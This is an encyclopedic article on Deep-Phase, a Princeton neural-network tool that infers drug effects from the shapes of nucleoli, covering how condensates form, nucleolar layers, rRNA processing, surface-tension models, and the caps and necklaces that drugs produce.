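# Deep-Phase: Princeton's AI tool for reading drug effects from the shape of cellular condensates

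## Biomolecular condensates, the nucleolus and the Princeton study

Deep-Phase is a tool for reading the effects of drugs from microscope images of cells. It uses a neural network, a model that learns to recognize patterns from examples, to analyze the shapes of biomolecular condensates, which are droplet-like concentrations of proteins and RNA with no membrane around them. Clifford Brangwynne's laboratory at Princeton University built the tool mainly to study the nucleolus, the largest condensate in the cell nucleus, where a cell begins to assemble ribosomes, its protein-making machines. The journal *Cell* published the work on June 4, 2026, under the title *Deep Learning of Functional Perturbations from Condensate Morphology*.

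The study's first author is Anita Donlic, a postdoctoral researcher. She and Troy Comi, a research software engineer, trained the network, according to Princeton University's *Sorting cells' inner structures provides new path to drug development*. Their co-authors include Lifei Jiang and Sofia Quinodoz, who were joint first authors of a 2025 study of the layers inside the nucleolus. Funders included the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a Princeton materials center funded by the National Science Foundation, the St. Jude Collaborative on Membraneless Organelles, the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative and Princeton's own AI laboratory.

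The project had been public for about two years by then. *A Chemical Biology Toolkit to Understand and Target Biomolecular Condensates* (Đonlić, 2024) already described a pilot drug screen and a network trained on drug-treated nucleoli. Đonlić is the same researcher under another spelling of her name. A preprint followed in August 2025, and its abstract uses the name Deep-Phase.

### How a condensate forms

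In 2009 a team under Anthony Hyman in Dresden that included Brangwynne studied P granules, specks of protein and RNA that have no membrane, in the embryo of a small worm. The team found that the granules condensed at one end of the cell, like raindrops in moist air, and dissolved at the other. Biologists had long believed that order inside a cell depended on compartments with membranes, such as mitochondria. Scientific American's *Mysterious Blobs Found inside Cells Are Rewriting the Story* recounts how researchers then found similar specks almost everywhere they looked. In 2017 Hyman, Michael Rosen and their colleagues proposed "biomolecular condensates" as the umbrella term.

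The P granules form by phase separation, the process that also separates oil and vinegar in a salad dressing. A protein stays evenly dissolved up to a certain concentration. Above that, the surplus molecules gather into a dense phase, and the rest remain in a dilute phase around it. Feric, Vaidya and colleagues (2016), in *Coexisting liquid phases underlie nucleolar sub-compartments*, found such thresholds for two purified proteins of the nucleolus. In salt water with a little ribosomal RNA, fibrillarin formed droplets at about 600 nanomolar and was roughly 50 times as concentrated in them as in the surrounding liquid. Nucleophosmin needed about 2 micromolar and twenty times as much RNA.

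Many weak attractions hold a condensate together, whereas a conventional protein complex relies on a few tight, selective ones. Condensate proteins often have floppy stretches with no fixed fold and sticky patches along them, and RNA, a long charged chain, adds more points of contact. Because these attractions are weak, small changes can alter a condensate. Gutierrez and Tyler (2026), in *Nucleolar expansion*, list acidity, dissolved ions, the ratio of RNA to protein, and the chemical groups that enzymes attach to proteins. Any of these can shift a condensate along a range from liquid through gel to nearly solid, so the word "droplet" fits some condensates well and others badly. For some of the smallest clusters, which form where genes are active, researchers still dispute whether phase separation is involved.

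### The nucleolus as a droplet

Microscopists described the nucleolus long before anyone knew what it did. Felice Fontana sketched one in 1781, in a skin cell from an eel. Rudolf Wagner described it in 1835, and Gabriel Valentin named it in 1839, calling it a "nucleus within the nucleus", according to *Tidying-up the plant nuclear space*. In the early 1930s, Heitz and Barbara McClintock linked it to specific sites on the chromosomes. Experiments in the 1960s showed that those sites hold the genes for ribosomal RNA and that the cell copies those genes into RNA in the nucleolus (Schöfer and Weipoltshammer, 2018, *Nucleolus and chromatin*).

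The idea that the nucleolus is a separate liquid phase also predates the condensate field. *Evidence for and against Liquid-Liquid Phase Separation in the Nucleus* notes that Ehrenberg proposed it in 1946, after seeing that nucleoli are round, respond to temperature and scale with the size of the nucleus. Brangwynne, Mitchison and Hyman (2011) later measured how nucleoli flow in *Active liquid-like behavior of nucleoli determines their size and shape*. They used immature egg cells of the frog *Xenopus laevis*, whose nuclei are nearly half a millimeter across and contain 1,000 to 1,500 nucleoli, mostly free of the chromosomes that complicate measurements in ordinary cells.

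The team made nucleoli visible with a fluorescent tag on nucleophosmin. The 2,859 nucleoli they measured were close to spherical, with the longest diameter exceeding the shortest by only 7% on average. A solid that grew evenly in all directions would also be round, so the team looked at what happened when nucleoli touched. Two touching nucleoli formed an hourglass shape, then relaxed into one sphere over about 2,000 seconds, with no change in total volume. When the researchers pushed two together with a fine needle, the pair usually fused after a delay of up to about five minutes. The distribution of nucleolus sizes also followed the power law that a simulation produces when small droplets keep arriving, drift about and merge.

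For a simple liquid drop in a thinner medium, the time τ that a fusing pair takes to round up grows with its size ℓ:

τ ≈ (η/γ) · ℓ

Here η is the viscosity of the drop and γ its surface tension, the energy needed to enlarge the surface by a unit of area. Seventy-seven fusion events gave a roughly straight line with a slope of 46 seconds per micrometer. The slope gives only the ratio η/γ, so Brangwynne and his co-authors had to estimate the surface tension from general physical arguments to get a viscosity, which came out at roughly a million times that of water. Feric and colleagues later measured the surface tension directly, from how a very large fused nucleolus sags under its own weight, and found it about 25 times lower than the estimate. Combined with their own fusion times, this implies a viscosity closer to ten thousand times that of water, though the nucleolus behaves as a liquid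 at either value.

The team also reported in 2011 that when they depleted the nuclei of ATP, the molecule that powers most chemical work in a cell, fusing nucleoli took about ten times longer on average to become round, though the times varied widely. This result bears more directly on drugs because it suggested that the physical state of the nucleolus depended on the chemistry in and around it.

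*Viscoelasticity and advective flow of RNA underlies nucleolar form and function* (2023) describes nucleoli outside frog eggs that were still not round hours after fusing, while artificial droplets in the nucleus became round quickly. This is probably good news for anyone hoping to learn something from shape, since the shape of a drop that always relaxed to a sphere would carry little information.

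### Three layers and the proteins that mark them

A nucleolus in a human cell has three layers. The innermost is the fibrillar center (FC), which holds the ribosomal genes and RNA polymerase I (Pol I), the enzyme that copies them. Around it lies the dense fibrillar component (DFC), where early processing of the new RNA occurs. The outermost layer is the granular component (GC), where ribosomal subunits assemble. One nucleolus contains many small FC–DFC cores within a single body of GC. Feric and colleagues showed that the layers behave as liquids that do not mix, and differences in surface tension help keep them in order.

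The names describe what electron microscopists saw: pale round areas, darker fibers around them, and a grainy mass that gives the nucleolus its outline. For decades they disagreed about where copying happens. Some placed it in the FC, where Pol I is abundant, while others placed it in the DFC and regarded the FC as a store of idle enzyme. Schöfer and Weipoltshammer report at least some consensus that copying happens at the boundary between the two, and more recent work also places it there.

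The layers look alike under a light microscope. To tell them apart, researchers either fuse a fluorescent tag to a protein that concentrates in one layer or apply an antibody that binds to that protein.

| Layer | Usual marker | What the marker is |
|---|---|---|
| FC | UBF (upstream binding factor), or a part of Pol I | UBF binds the ribosomal genes and helps to start their copying |
| DFC | Fibrillarin | A protein with an enzymatic part that adds methyl groups |
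| GC | Nucleophosmin (NPM1) or nucleolin | Abundant proteins of the outer layer |

The choice of marker protein varies between laboratories. *Nucleolar sub-compartments in motion during rRNA synthesis inhibition* (Tchelidze, Benassarou and colleagues, 2017) uses UBF to track the FC, while *Distinct states of nucleolar stress induced by anticancer drugs* pairs UBF with nucleolin. Each marker shows only where that protein is. If a drug drives nucleophosmin out of the nucleolus, the GC fades from the image even if the rest of the layer hasn't moved.

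### One ribosomal RNA molecule from gene to subunit

Ribosomal RNA (rRNA) forms the core of the ribosome. According to *The Nucleolus in Human Disease* (Delfino, Xuan and colleagues, 2026), humans carry about 200 to 600 copies of the main rRNA gene, spread over five pairs of chromosomes, and these copies account for about 60% of all transcription in the cell.

Each RNA molecule starts forming at the boundary between the FC and DFC. UBF and a second group of proteins bind to the start of a gene and recruit Pol I, which then moves along the DNA and builds a matching RNA chain about 13,300 units long. At an estimated 95 units per second, this takes a little over two minutes. More than a hundred Pol I molecules can copy the same gene at once, each building its own chain.

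The result is a precursor containing three of the four rRNAs a ribosome needs (18S, 5.8S and 28S), with spacer sequences between them and at both ends. Processing removes the spacers and chemically modifies the RNA, mostly by adding methyl groups at set positions or converting one of the RNA's building blocks into a variant form. Small RNAs with proteins attached guide the enzymes to the right positions. Much of this processing starts while Pol I is still copying the DNA.

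Quinodoz, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping and engineering RNA-driven architecture of the multiphase nucleolus*, timed the RNA's journey through the nucleolus. They fed human cells a modified RNA building block for 15 minutes to label all RNA made in that window, then switched the cells back to the normal one. They imaged some samples to locate the labeled RNA and sequenced others to identify which cuts had taken place. The first cuts came within about 15 minutes, near the FC–DFC boundary. The middle ones came at roughly 30 to 60 minutes, as the RNA passed from the DFC into the GC. The last came between 60 and 120 minutes, as it left the GC for the surrounding nucleus. These times are averages over many molecules, because the method does not follow individual ones.

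By the time the RNA enters the GC, the nucleolus has largely finished processing the 18S part, which belongs to the small ribosomal subunit. The 5.8S and 28S parts belong to the large subunit and take longer. In the GC, ribosomal proteins continue to assemble on the RNA. The finished small subunit has about 33 proteins and the large subunit about 47. The large subunit also takes up the fourth rRNA, 5S, which a different polymerase makes outside the nucleolus. Both subunits then leave the nucleus through its pores and mature in the cytoplasm.

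### From chemistry to shape, and back

Most of the contents of a nucleolus are continually replaced. When Feric and colleagues bleached a spot in frog nucleoli with a laser, fresh fluorescent nucleophosmin moved in with a time constant of about a minute. The rRNA passes through within about two hours. A nucleolus keeps its form only as long as the supply of molecules continues, and no membrane holds the old arrangement in place when a drug interrupts the supply.

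The speed of the response supports this. Quinodoz and colleagues gave cells flavopiridol, a drug that blocks nearly every step of rRNA processing but leaves Pol I running. After an hour, unprocessed RNA was collecting at the surface of the GC without entering it, and the GC had separated from the inner layers. Once the team washed the drug out, the layers rejoined within about 30 to 60 minutes, about as long as new rRNA normally takes to reach the GC. Actinomycin D, which stops the copying of the genes, acts on a similar timescale. Tchelidze and colleagues saw nucleoli reorganize completely in two to three hours when they added the drug straight to the dish, and in around seven hours when they pumped it in to raise the concentration gradually. A single picture therefore reflects the drug, its dose and the time since treatment.

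The chemistry inside a condensate affects its shape. The question behind Deep-Phase is whether an image of that shape is enough to tell what a drug has done to the chemistry. Đonlić wrote in 2024 that the link between a condensate's function and its change of shape was "not well understood". Size alone, for example, cannot show whether a nucleolus is making more ribosomes or has stalled. Pathologists use the size, number and form of nucleoli as signs of malignancy, and a larger nucleolus often means more ribosome production. But Gutierrez and Tyler point to aging yeast, whose nucleoli swell with no rise in ribosome production, and to the motor neurons of people with spinal muscular atrophy, where enlarged nucleoli may reflect stalled production.

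An image alone can reveal a drug's effect only if different disturbances leave different patterns and stronger disturbances leave stronger ones. The Princeton group tested this with drugs whose targets were already known. Each drug blocked a particular step of ribosome production, so the chemical cause behind every training image was known. The network learned to tell the normal form of the nucleolus from two disturbed ones, caps and necklaces. A new drug that produces a familiar shape may be acting in the same way as the known drugs, but a shape can have several causes. Gutierrez and Tyler note that breaks in the ribosomal DNA also make caps form at the edge of the nucleolus.

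## How ribosomal RNA gives the nucleolus its layers

Surface tension is the leading explanation for how rRNA affects the shape of the nucleolus, and so for how drugs that disturb rRNA could leave recognizable shapes. The RNA in each layer affects how much energy is needed to form the layer's boundaries, and the balance of these energies determines which layer lies inside which.

### Which liquid ends up inside

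Let A be the DFC together with the FC, B the GC, and C the nucleoplasm, the fluid that fills the rest of the nucleus. Each pair of liquids has its own surface tension, written γ(AC) for the boundary between A and C.

Start with a bare drop of A in C. Every unit of its surface costs γ(AC). If B spreads over the drop as a thin film, the A–C boundary disappears and two others replace it: A–B on the inside of the film and B–C on the outside. B therefore engulfs A when the two new boundaries together cost less than the old one. Swapping the letters gives the conditions for the other two arrangements:

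- Normal order, with the GC around the DFC: γ(AC) > γ(AB) + γ(BC)
- Inverted order, with the DFC around the GC: γ(BC) > γ(AB) + γ(AC)
- Separation, with nucleoplasm between them: γ(AB) > γ(AC) + γ(BC)

Quinodoz and colleagues give the first two conditions for the nucleolus, and the third follows from the same argument. No two conditions can hold at once, because together they would require a negative tension. If none holds, the drops stick to each other and each keeps part of its surface exposed to C.

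An example makes this concrete. Take one drop of A and one of B with equal volumes, and let each have a surface area of 1 on its own. If one engulfs the other, the outer surface encloses twice the volume and has an area of 2^(2/3), or about 1.587. The total energies are then:

- A inside B: γ(AB) + 1.587 · γ(BC)
- B inside A: γ(AB) + 1.587 · γ(AC)
- Apart: γ(AC) + γ(BC)

The tensions in this table are invented and have no units.

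| γ(AC) | γ(AB) | γ(BC) | Condition that holds | Energy, A inside B | Energy, B inside A | Energy, apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 4 | Normal: 10 > 3 + 4 | **9.3** | 18.9 | 14 |
| 4 | 3 | 10 | Inverted: 10 > 3 + 4 | 18.9 | **9.3** | 14 |
| 4 | 10 | 3 | Separation: 10 > 4 + 3 | 14.8 | 16.3 | **7** |

In each row, the lowest-energy arrangement is the one the condition predicts. The first two rows have the same tension between the DFC and the GC, but the two layers' tensions with the nucleoplasm are swapped. A nucleolus could therefore in principle turn inside out without changing the tension between its layers.

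The order of the layers changes in steps as the tensions change. Suppose γ(AC) falls from 10 while the other two tensions stay at 3 and 4. The DFC remains fully covered until γ(AC) reaches 7. Between 7 and 1, the drops stay attached but more of the DFC is exposed as γ(AC) falls. Below 1, the DFC spreads over the GC. A mild disturbance could therefore change the tensions without changing the order of the layers.

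Surface tension exists because a molecule at a boundary has fewer of its preferred neighbors than one in the interior. It depends on the molecules on each side, which in the nucleolus include a great deal of unfinished rRNA. Quinodoz and colleagues proposed that when rRNA processing stalls, RNA builds up in the wrong layer and changes the surface tensions.

### Blocking one step at a time

The team worked out its timetable of rRNA cuts in a line of human breast cells. They averaged the positions of the three layers over 4,274 nucleoli and imaged the labeled RNA in about 450 to 720 nucleoli at each of eight time points. Finished rRNA is so abundant in cells that it hid the signal from new RNA, and the team had to remove this background to follow the cuts by sequencing. The same sequencing also detected methyl groups. Most were in place within 30 minutes, but a few appeared only after 60 to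 90 minutes, when the RNA was moving into the GC. To check the timetable, the researchers used fluorescent probes that stick to the RNA only while a given site remains uncut. They found these uncut forms in the layers expected from the timetable.

These results show that RNA processing and outward movement occur together. To test whether the movement depends on the processing, the team blocked it. In the flavopiridol experiment, uncut RNA stayed outside the GC and the GC separated from the inner layers, which suggests that the movement does depend on processing. But flavopiridol also interferes with RNA polymerase II, the enzyme that copies protein-coding genes, so changes elsewhere in the cell might have caused its effect on the nucleolus's shape.

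Quinodoz and colleagues next chose a much narrower target, the small RNA U3. U3 pairs with the 5′ external transcribed spacer, the stretch at the front of the precursor that the cell later removes. This pairing is an early step in making the small ribosomal subunit. They depleted U3 with antisense oligonucleotides, short synthetic strands that bind to a chosen RNA. This slowed two cuts in the spacer, while processing for the large subunit continued. RNA entered the GC more slowly, and the nucleolus turned inside out, with the FC and DFC at the edge and the GC in the middle.

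The inversion began within 8 hours and took 24 to 48 hours to develop fully. Over that time, the number of nucleoli fell from two or three per cell to one. The inverted nucleoli still had many separate FCs, which suggests that Pol I was still copying the genes. When copying stops, the FCs also move to the edge, but they fuse into a few large caps.

Partly depleting fibrillarin, a protein that works with U3, partly inverted the layers. Depleting RPL5 (a protein of the large subunit) or U8 (a small RNA that helps process large-subunit RNA) also slowed the outward flow, but the nucleoli took on different shapes. A general slowdown therefore isn't enough to invert the layers. The two pathways aren't completely separate, though, since losing RPL5 or U8 also disrupted some of the cuts involved in making small-subunit RNA.

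### Nucleoli built from plasmids

Going without U3 for a day or two may harm a cell in many ways, any of which might affect its nucleoli. To avoid this problem, the team made extra nucleoli from DNA that they could edit. According to Rockefeller University's *Scientists discover new method for reprogramming organelles*, Sebastian Klinge's laboratory supplied this DNA as plasmids, small rings that carry a human rRNA gene. Unique tag sequences in the 18S and 28S regions distinguished the plasmid's RNA from the cell's own.

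In human kidney cells, the plasmids produced new nucleoli with the usual three layers and about the usual size. Their rRNA reached the cytoplasm and became part of ribosomes. The researchers then tested shortened versions of the gene. A plasmid with only the small-subunit part produced an FC inside a ring of DFC, with no GC around it. A plasmid with only the large-subunit part attracted both DFC and GC proteins, although the DFC formed less distinct rings. The GC seems to need large-subunit RNA to form.

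To invert the layers, the team mutated two short sites in the spacer where U3 normally pairs. The new nucleoli were inverted even when the same nucleus also held a normal nucleolus made from the cell's own genes, so general cell stress is an unlikely cause. Changing U3 to match the mutated sites restored the pairing. The layers then largely returned to their normal order, and 18S rRNA again reached the cytoplasm.

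This rescue is probably the best evidence in the study, because a side effect of the first mutation would have no obvious reason to disappear when a second mutation restored the pairing. The comparison of layer order used only 9 to 19 plasmid-built nucleoli for each version, but the differences were large. The effect also appeared with the small-subunit plasmid, which makes no GC. There, the same mutations put the FC outside the DFC.

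RNA that could not pair with U3 stayed trapped in the DFC, which grew larger. Quinodoz said in Princeton Engineering's *New tool allows researchers to track assembly of cells’ protein-making machines* that the layers have "essential quality control checkpoints". On this view, the DFC holds RNA until the cell has cut it correctly, and when cutting fails, the trapped RNA changes the nucleolus's shape.

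To connect the trapped RNA with surface tension, the team simulated a DFC, a GC and the surrounding nucleoplasm, with rRNA that forms, matures and moves between them. When they slowed the spacer cut, unprocessed RNA built up in the simulated DFC and the layers inverted. When they reduced all rRNA, as a Pol I inhibitor would, caps formed. Reducing only the large-subunit RNA removed the GC.

The evidence that RNA processing controls the order of the layers is stronger than the evidence that surface tension is the reason. The inversion was observed in cells, while the changes in tension come from a simulation. One model produces all three shapes, which is encouraging, but only with an added term in which rRNA interacts with two nucleolar components at once.

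### Why nucleoli are not round

Surface tension cannot explain why human nucleoli stay lumpy. The dense, inactive DNA packed around them might hold them in that shape. *Viscoelasticity and advective flow of RNA underlies nucleolar form and function* tested this by depleting two proteins that help to organize or stiffen that DNA. The nucleoli became less round, so the surrounding DNA had been helping to make them round.

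To find a cause inside the nucleolus, the team built a model in which new rRNA flows outward from each FC and, at steady state, leaves at the surface as fast as it is produced. The model predicts where the surface should be from only two inputs, the positions of the FC centers and the total volume. Its predictions matched the real outlines with an R² of 0.96 ± 0.01, where 1 would be a perfect fit. Some of that agreement would arise under almost any model, since the FCs lie inside the nucleolus and their positions already indicate much of its outline. Stronger evidence for the flow is that nucleoli became rounder when the researchers stopped transcription with actinomycin D for four hours.

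Labeled RNA moved away from the FCs at about 1 ångström per second, or roughly 0.4 micrometers per hour. Random diffusion would have spread the signal out without shifting its peak, but the peak itself moved. Physicists compare the two kinds of motion with the Péclet number:

Pe = v · L / D

Here v is the speed of the flow, L a typical distance and D the diffusion constant. A value well above 1 means that flow dominates. The team estimated 2.3 ± 0.1, which they regard as a lower limit because blurring by the microscope makes diffusion look faster than it is.

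The RNA also diffused about 5,000 times more slowly than nucleophosmin. In a simple liquid, the difference in size would make it only about 15 times slower. A newly made precursor would be about 10 micrometers long if stretched out, several times the width of the nucleolus, and the team calculated that the chains are crowded enough to tangle. They describe the nucleolus as a partly solid gel of RNA with proteins moving through its gaps. As the RNA matures, it folds compactly and comes loose. They acknowledge that sticky contacts between chains, rather than tangles, might explain some of the slowness.

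FCs stay small and scattered until Pol I stops. Ordinary droplets would merge, because one large drop has less surface than many small drops of the same total volume. *Nascent ribosomal RNA act as surfactant that suppresses growth of fibrillar centers* (Yamamoto, Yamazaki and colleagues, 2023) argues that unfinished RNA acts on the FC surface as soap does on oil.

RNA polymerase I (Pol I) anchors each growing RNA chain to the fibrillar center (FC), and the front end of the chain extends into the surrounding dense fibrillar component (DFC). That end is about 30 nanometers across when relaxed and can stretch to about 130. The DFC is about 100 nanometers thick, so the chains must be stretched nearly to their limit to span it. The chains also push sideways against each other, and this pressure opposes the surface tension that would otherwise make the FCs merge. The theory predicts how much the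 FCs should grow as transcription falls. When Yamamoto and colleagues lowered transcription with different doses of two Pol I inhibitors, the relationship between FC size and transcription was consistent with the prediction.

Ribosomal RNA (rRNA) appears to affect the nucleolus in at least three ways: its processing sets the order of the layers, its flow shapes the outline, and its unfinished chains limit the size of the fibrillar centers. An image contains traces of all three effects, and a drug may affect some more than others.

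### Other laboratories on the 5′ spacer

Three weeks after the Princeton paper appeared online, a team led by Chen Lingling in Shanghai published a map of rRNA processing in *Nature*. According to the Chinese Academy of Sciences' *Researchers Reveal Spatiotemporal Coordination Between Pre-rRNA Processing and Nucleolar Architecture* (2025), the team labeled RNA and imaged single RNA molecules. Cells processed small-subunit RNA in the inner regions, mostly within 30 minutes, and large-subunit RNA later and farther out. This agrees well with the Princeton timetable. The Shanghai group counts four layers because it treats the outer edge of the DFC as a separate region.

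Chen's team also compared cells that divide at different rates. Slowly dividing cells had fewer and larger FC–DFC units, processed small-subunit RNA less efficiently and made fewer ribosomes. Blocking processing with antisense strands against the 5′ spacer produced the same structural defects. The abstract of the preprint, *Pre-rRNA spatial distribution and functional organization of the nucleolus*, describes this as a disruption of the nested FC–DFC structure.

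The two laboratories agree that the spacer matters, but their results differ slightly. Princeton saw an inversion in which the FCs stayed numerous, while Shanghai saw fewer, larger units. The methods might explain the discrepancy, since depleting U3 is not the same as covering the spacer with a synthetic strand. The discrepancy is also a reason for caution in interpreting shapes, because disturbing the same step in two ways may produce different images.

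Chen's group also studied zebrafish, whose nucleoli have only two layers because the FC and DFC are merged. RNA flowed outward about seven times faster in nucleoli with three layers. Because species differ in many other ways, the team also introduced an artificial FC–DFC boundary into two-layered nucleoli, and processing became more efficient. If this holds up, RNA processing shapes the layers, which in turn make processing more efficient.

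A third group, Mendoza-Figueroa, Lavorando and colleagues, published related results in August 2026 in *rRNA 5′ETS Processing Contributes To Nucleolar Organization And Nuclear Architecture* (*Genes & Development*). They disrupted cutting of the spacer in a way that separated the effect of processing from that of transcription. The structure of the nucleolus changed markedly. Molecules in the altered nucleoli exchanged more slowly, and nucleophosmin had a different set of partners. Markers of densely packed DNA also shifted position. Quinodoz and colleagues had seen a similar change, in which this DNA no longer gathered around their inverted nucleoli. The slower exchange suggests that failed processing alters the material of the nucleolus as well as its arrangement.

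Ghosh, Sen and Mazumder (2026), in *Nucleolar reorganization on stress depends on physicochemical changes*, measured how far each FC lay from the edge of the nucleolus and how much new rRNA the same nucleolus contained. They used BMH-21, which inhibits Pol I, and 4-NQO, which damages DNA much as ultraviolet light does. New rRNA fell to about a third of normal after one hour of 4-NQO and to about a tenth after three hours of BMH-21. The less new rRNA remained, the closer the FCs were to the edge, so the change in shape grew with the disturbance. Finished rRNA fell less but did not keep the layers in place.

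DNA breaks can also produce caps, but one comparison in that study helps separate the effect of breaks from the effect of losing rRNA. Neocarzinostatin breaks both strands of DNA, yet at the dose used it barely changed the level of new rRNA, and the FCs moved little. Camptothecin, which also leads to breaks, lowered new rRNA and moved the FCs. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that DNA damage rearranges the nucleolus mainly by reducing rRNA. If they are right, this kind of image can show that RNA has been lost but is less useful for identifying the cause.

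### The dispute over phase separation

The surface-tension argument assumes that the layers are separate liquid phases, and some biologists think the field has accepted such claims too easily. *Evaluating phase separation in live cells* (McSwiggen, Mir and colleagues, 2019) examined 33 studies that claimed phase separation for 50 examples in living cells. The studies reported roundness in 48 of the examples but measured it in only six, and reported fusion in 35 but measured it in eight. Even when measured, roundness is weak evidence of phase separation in small structures, because anything near the resolution limit of a light microscope tends to look round.

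Most of the studies also used cells that made too much of the protein in question. This is a serious problem because droplet formation depends on concentration, so the excess protein may create droplets that a normal cell would never have.

McSwiggen and colleagues found a counterexample in herpes simplex virus, which forms compartments in the nucleus when it copies itself. These compartments are round, fuse and bend light differently from their surroundings, so by the usual criteria they are liquid droplets. But when the researchers tracked single molecules, they found that the molecules moved just as fast inside the compartments as outside and met no barrier at the edge. The compartments concentrate proteins because the proteins keep binding briefly to viral DNA.

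The laser-bleaching test that Feric and colleagues used on frog nucleoli is common in the field. McSwiggen and colleagues found that published recovery times varied nearly a thousandfold, and in each case the recovery was central to the claim of phase separation. In *Detecting and quantifying liquid–liquid phase separation in living cells*, Muzzopappa, Hummert and colleagues (2022) later compared phase separation directly with binding to clustered sites. Neither the standard bleaching test nor hexanediol, a chemical that dissolves weak contacts, could tell the two apart, but bleaching half of a condensate and checking whether its contents mixed internally did distinguish them. These findings have been slow to spread. *Phase separation in plants*, a 2026 review, accepts that no single feature is decisive but still lists hexanediol among the usual lines of evidence.

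The evidence for a liquid phase is stronger for the nucleolus than for most condensates. McSwiggen and colleagues say that several kinds of evidence support a liquid phase there, though they note that older explanations exist. The frog experiments measured roundness, fusion and surface tension, the kind of quantitative work they ask for. Quinodoz and colleagues attached the fluorescent tag to the cell's own copy of the nucleophosmin gene in breast cells, which avoids much of the worry about excess protein. The rRNA-flow study, however, added extra tagged nucleophosmin.

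Still, none of the newer experiments was designed to rule out the possibility that GC proteins gather around large-subunit RNA simply because they bind to it. Binding would also explain why a plasmid without this RNA produces no GC. Inversion is harder to explain this way, because the same components are present in a different order, but a sufficiently elaborate binding model might account for it. *High-resolution nuclear cell biology by cryo-electron tomography* describes direct images in which ribosome precursors become larger and more mature from the center of the nucleolus to its edge. This gradient is consistent with phase separation, but a gel that slowly pushes RNA outward could also produce it.

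The gel also complicates the simple conditions for engulfment, which describe liquids that have settled into their lowest-energy arrangement. A nucleolus never reaches that state because it keeps making RNA. Tension may still decide the order of the layers over many hours, while tangled RNA slows the change and distorts the outline. This would help explain why inversion takes a day or two, though some of the delay must come from the slow depletion of U3.

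The plasmid experiments show that changing a few letters in the RNA can invert a nucleolus, and that a matching change in U3 can largely reverse the effect. This causal link holds whether the layers are liquids, gels or clusters of bound molecules, so the dispute over which they are matters less for a tool that classifies images.

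## Caps, necklaces and other shapes that drugs produce

Biologists knew of two distinctive shapes of disturbed nucleoli, caps and necklaces, long before the Princeton group trained a network to recognize them. Caps form when a drug stops Pol I from copying the ribosomal genes, and necklaces form when a drug blocks certain kinases that RNA polymerase II (Pol II) depends on. Kinases are enzymes that attach phosphate groups to proteins. In *Nucleolar Stress*, Yang, Yang and Yi (2018) class caps as nucleolar "segregation" and call the unraveling that occurs when Pol II or kinases are blocked "fragmentation."

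### How a blocked polymerase leads to caps

Researchers usually stop Pol I with one of three drugs. Actinomycin D inserts itself into DNA, most readily in stretches rich in the letters G and C, such as the ribosomal genes, and stalls Pol I there. CX-5461 holds Pol I at the start of these genes. BMH-21 also inserts itself into GC-rich DNA, and it makes the cell destroy Pol I's largest subunit.

Actinomycin D blocks mainly Pol I at doses below about 10 nanomolar, according to Holmberg Olausson, Nistér and Lindström (2012), in *p53-Dependent and -Independent Nucleolar Stress Responses*. At several hundred nanomolar it also damages DNA and stops the other polymerases. BMH-21 better separates the loss of transcription from DNA damage, since Ghosh and colleagues found caps in cells treated with it but little sign of DNA damage. Losing transcription is therefore probably enough to produce a cap.

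Potapova, Unruh and colleagues (2023), in *Distinct states of nucleolar stress induced by anti-cancer drugs*, filmed caps forming in RPE1 cells, a non-tumor human line. They tagged nucleolin to follow the GC and UBF to follow the FC, then added CX-5461. Within an hour the nucleoli shrank and became round, some of the nucleolin dissolved into the nucleoplasm, and UBF condensed into bright spots at the edge. Nucleolin also moved more freely, recovering half its fluorescence 2.9 seconds after bleaching, compared with 4.6 seconds in untreated cells. UBF took 12 to 14 seconds with or without the drug, which suggests that it stayed bound to the ribosomal genes and that a cap therefore contains the genes as well as their proteins.

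Ghosh and colleagues saw the structure in more detail by embedding cells in a gel that swells about fourfold in water and pulls neighboring molecules apart. In untreated cells, UBF formed shells about 0.2 micrometers across, each inside a fibrillarin shell of about 0.34 micrometers. After treatment with BMH-21, the shells merged into compact bodies at the edge of the nucleolus, with UBF facing the nucleoplasm and fibrillarin facing the GC. What little unfinished rRNA remained formed a ring around the cap.

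Surface tension may explain this. Without growing RNA chains to hold them apart, the FCs and their DFC coats fuse into larger bodies. *Treacle controls the nucleolar response to rDNA breaks via TOPBP1 recruitment* proposes that this fused material then separates from the GC and moves to the surface. The DFC ends up between the FC and the GC, as *Recent advances in the nucleolar responses to DNA double-strand breaks* describes.

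The DNA must also play a part, because the merging stops well short of a single drop, and each cap generally holds the ribosomal genes of a single chromosome site. Tchelidze and colleagues found that the condensed DNA in the nucleolus contracts as the FCs gather, so it may help pull them together, though the timing alone doesn't establish which process drives the other.

Potapova and colleagues also obtained a result that a purely liquid model does not easily explain. They tagged the cell's own nucleophosmin and bleached either all or part of a nucleolus. If the nucleolus were a simple droplet, it should recover faster when only partly bleached, because molecules could move in from the unbleached side. But the half-recovery times did not differ significantly, at about 24 seconds for part of a nucleolus and 28 seconds for a whole one. They were also similar after CX-5461. The team concluded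 that phase separation and specific binding probably both shape the nucleolus.

Caps also attract proteins from elsewhere in the nucleus, such as FUS, an RNA-binding protein. In *Compromised paraspeckle formation as a pathogenic factor in FUSopathies*, FUS formed typical crescent-shaped caps after actinomycin D, but after DRB, a drug that blocks Pol II, it gathered around the nucleolus without forming caps. Caps made of different proteins may overlap only partly, so the choice of marker can affect whether an image shows a cap and how large it looks.

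Several other drugs also produce caps. Doxorubicin and its relatives insert themselves into DNA and block topoisomerase II, an enzyme that untangles DNA. Every drug of this kind that disturbed nucleoli in Potapova's screen produced caps. THZ1, which inhibits the kinase CDK7, also produced them, possibly because it damages DNA.

### How blocked kinases lead to necklaces

Pol II pauses soon after it starts to copy a gene. The kinase CDK9 releases it by adding phosphate groups to Pol II and to the proteins that hold it in place (*Perspective of Cyclin-dependent kinase 9 (CDK9) as a Drug Target*). DRB and flavopiridol both block this step, but they also strongly affect the nucleolus.

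In cells treated with DRB, the ribosomal DNA unfolds and stretches out. Holmberg Olausson and colleagues write that antibodies against fibrillarin or Pol I then reveal a beaded strand, while the remains of the GC appear as separate dark dots. According to *Targeting Ribosome Biogenesis in Cancer*, the strand is most likely a row of ribosomal genes that Pol I is still copying. If so, a necklace differs from a cap in that the cell continues to make precursor rRNA but fails to process it.

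One explanation for the failure is a shortage of small RNAs. Burger, Mühl and colleagues (2013), in *Cyclin-dependent kinase 9 links RNA polymerase II transcription to processing*, found that depleting CDK9 sharply lowered the level of U8, a small RNA that Pol II makes. Without enough U8, the cell cannot trim the far end of the precursor, and long, unprocessed molecules build up. The GC seems to need large-subunit RNA, so this could explain why it falls apart. Burger and colleagues also blocked rRNA processing with α-amanitin, a mushroom poison that inhibits Pol II directly, which supports the idea that the problem begins with Pol II.

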